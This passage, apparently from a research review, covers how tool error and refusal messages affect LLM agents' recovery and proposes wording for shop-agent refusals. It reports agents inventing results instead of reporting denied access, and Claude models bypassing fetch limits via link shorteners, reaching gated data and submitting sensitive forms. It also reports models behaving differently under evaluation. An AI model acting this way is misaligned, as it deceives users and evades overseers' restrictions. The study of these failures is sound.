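Sankar and colleagues added the rule, the evidence and the hint together, so their experiment can't show which helped. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, varied the wording more finely. They replayed tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard up to a certain call, made that call fail, and let the agent continue from the same saved state with different error texts. They tested five OpenAI models in 168 such situations, giving each model each text three times. They counted an agent as having recovered if the records were in the correct state at the end of the turn.

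For mistakes in the call itself, such as a missing argument or a wrong unit, the wording made almost no difference, presumably because the agent could see the mistake in its own call. For three other failures it mattered a great deal:

| Text returned | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and a step the agent cannot take | 45% | 0% | 8% |
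| The cause and a general step | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |

When a refusal message gave only a general step, such as "Wait before retrying.", agents left the task unfinished in 94% of trials. They usually succeeded when the message was "Wait a few seconds and call" followed by the tool's name. Other messages suggested a step that agents couldn't take, such as running a terminal command when they had no terminal. This reduced GPT-6 Astra's performance the most. When its login had expired, it recovered in 75% of trials if the message gave only the cause, but in 6% if the message also included the command. It then usually left the repair to the user, even though a login tool was on its list.

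Error messages that suggest a next step are common. Xu and Wu found 949 of them in a survey of 150 widely used MCP servers. Half of the suggested steps depend on something about the caller that the server can't detect, such as whether it has a terminal. Programmers who can't edit a server can have a model delete the suggestion before the agent reads it, which raised the rate of recovery from expired logins back to 82%. Deleting it would do harm where the agent needs the suggestion, as agents did when permissions were missing.

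A policy refusal is most like the missing permission, because the reason lies outside the call. But every task in Xu and Wu's study had a repair, so an agent that stopped always failed. In a shop, stopping is often correct, and a message that encourages another attempt could make things worse.

For a refusal that leaves a way forward, these results favour a message with the rule, the fact that conflicts with it and a next step the agent can take. A final refusal needs the same first two parts and a clear statement that no call will help. τ-bench's "non-delivered order cannot be exchanged" gives only the rule. Mara's cases might get these messages:

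| Refused call | Message |
|---|---|
| Cancel order A17 | "The shop cancels only pending orders. A17 has arrived. If the customer wants to send items back, offer a return with `return_delivered_order_items`." |
| Exchange the shirt in A17 a second time | "Each order allows one exchange request. A17 already has one. Do not repeat the call. Tell the customer that the shop has the request." |
| Cancel the economy flight | "This reservation meets none of the four grounds for cancelling. It is a week old, in economy and uninsured, and the airline is operating the flight. No other call can change this. Tell the customer." |
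| Change order C31 | "This order is not in the customer's account. Ask for the number of one of their own orders." |

The last message leaves out that C31 belongs to Jonas, because the agent might pass this on.

The next step also has to make the condition true, not just pass the check. If a message lists the cancellation reasons the shop accepts, the agent may pick one that the customer never gave. LedgerAgent made a similar mistake when it suggested adding insurance after booking.

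### Where the message appears

The same words can affect an agent differently depending on where they appear in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with three types of error. Each error came with one sentence of guidance on the correct response: repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct it after an error that names a wrong value, or stop and tell the user after a denial of access.

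The position of the error message and guidance can greatly affect whether a model stops, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B. With the error left in the tool's result and no guidance, the model stopped correctly after 95% of the errors it couldn't fix. The rate fell to 2% when the software deleted the failed call and put the error and guidance in a user message. It was 100% when the software kept the failed call and put the same text in a new user message after it. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases even with "Do not call any tool again." With a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59. Excluding these two models, the two placements worked about equally well on average.

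Small models tend to copy a failed call that stays in the transcript. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), six small models reproduced a failed call word for word on 19% of items once the call and its error were in the transcript, compared with 0% before. But Woo and colleagues summarise experiments with very small models in which starting again without the failed attempt led to the most repeats, while a description of the failure from the surrounding software removed 76% of the added tendency to repeat.

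Woo and colleagues then built software that recognises errors and adds the new message automatically. The software raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which had 24 longer tasks.

The added message was also tested on a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service and save a result. With the message, the agent told the user in all 12 runs that the service had denied access. Without it, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of its runs and wrote a file with invented results in 33%, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50%. These percentages are rough because each model had only six such tasks, but inventing the data is a clear case of avoiding an obstacle instead of reporting it.

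Their guidance for temporary faults tells the agent that repeating the call should work. They tested this guidance on read-only and benchmark tools, and they warn against using it for writes that are unsafe to repeat, such as a refund without an idempotency key.

### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports similar behaviour by Claude models outside benchmarks, on real websites and servers. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required a token or a fee, and it used link shorteners to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. It also submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

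These cases show that such workarounds happen, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour.

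In τ²-bench, an agent can reach the database only through about a dozen tools, so if a gate refuses a write, the agent can try another tool, talk to the customer or stop. An agent with a web browser or a command line has many more routes to the same data, and a check on one doesn't cover the rest. The restrictions on such an agent may also be less explicit. The τ²-bench airline agent has the cancellation rule in its prompt, but an agent that meets a fee or a limit on the length of an address isn't told whether it may look for another way.

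Safety evaluations may make agents look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Giving the correct purpose and giving a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions, so some bad responses in tests may come from a model's wrong guess about what the test is measuring.
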